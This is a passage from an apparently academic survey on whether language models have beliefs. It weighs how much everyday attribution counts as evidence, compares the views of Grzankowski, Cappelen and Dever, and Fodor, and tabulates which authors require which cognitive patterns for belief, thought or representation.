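Many users would probably speak of chatbots as believing things whether or not chatbots had beliefs, because developers train them on human writing and then on what people like to hear. Suppose the probability that users speak this way is 0.9 if chatbots have beliefs and 0.8 if they don't. Someone who started out 50% confident that chatbots have beliefs should then become only about 53% confident on learning that users do speak this way. Our habit of attributing beliefs to dogs is better evidence that dogs have them, because nobody shaped a dog's behaviour by training it on human conversation.

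Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models may have a lean kind of belief that lacks much of the richness of human belief. Such a belief must still meet Fodor's three requirements, one of which is that it plays the causal role folk psychology gives to beliefs. Everyday attribution may justify looking for such a state, but only evidence about its causal role can show that a model has one.

Cappelen and Dever rely much more heavily on everyday observation. They argue that ChatGPT understands, so it must have whatever grounding understanding requires. A sceptic might argue instead that understanding requires grounding and ChatGPT has none, so it understands nothing. Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by saying that they are far more certain that ChatGPT understands questions than they are of any philosophical theory.

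When a language model fails to show one of the folk patterns, it is sometimes sensible to conclude that beliefs don't require that pattern, since we reason the same way about human beings. But if this conclusion always followed, no experiment could count against the view that a language model has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues' position is better here because they accept that sufficiently serious failures could overturn the everyday view.

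### Who requires which patterns

Cappelen and Dever don't make belief depend in advance on any of the seven patterns. Other authors require some of them, but usually for belief or thought rather than representation. Goldstein and Levinstein are the main exception, because they use world models to test a condition on representation.

| Pattern | Who asks for it | What they ask it of |
|---|---|---|
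| Tracking a situation and generalising | Goldstein and Levinstein, as evidence of a world model; Yetman includes robust behaviour in a set of sufficient conditions | Representation |
| Causal reasoning | Goldstein and Levinstein, as part of a world model; Tiehen, as part of a theory of mind | Representation for Goldstein and Levinstein; beliefs about minds for Tiehen |
| Multi-step inference | Fodor; Stoljar and Zhang, who expect most of a thinker's inferences to be correct. Gottlieb and colleagues allow thought without it | Belief for Fodor; thought for Stoljar and Zhang |
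| Systematicity | Fodor and Pylyshyn; Klein asks for the structured formats that would support it | Thought and the representations behind it; for Klein, processing language as people do |
| Revising on evidence | Helton and Shanahan, who require the ability; Stoljar and Zhang | Belief for Helton and Shanahan; thought for Stoljar and Zhang |
| Consistency across wording and negation | Herrmann and Levinstein, to some degree | Belief only |
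| Acting so as to satisfy desires given beliefs | Fodor, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson; Herrmann and Levinstein require that a belief guide what the model writes | Belief and desire only |
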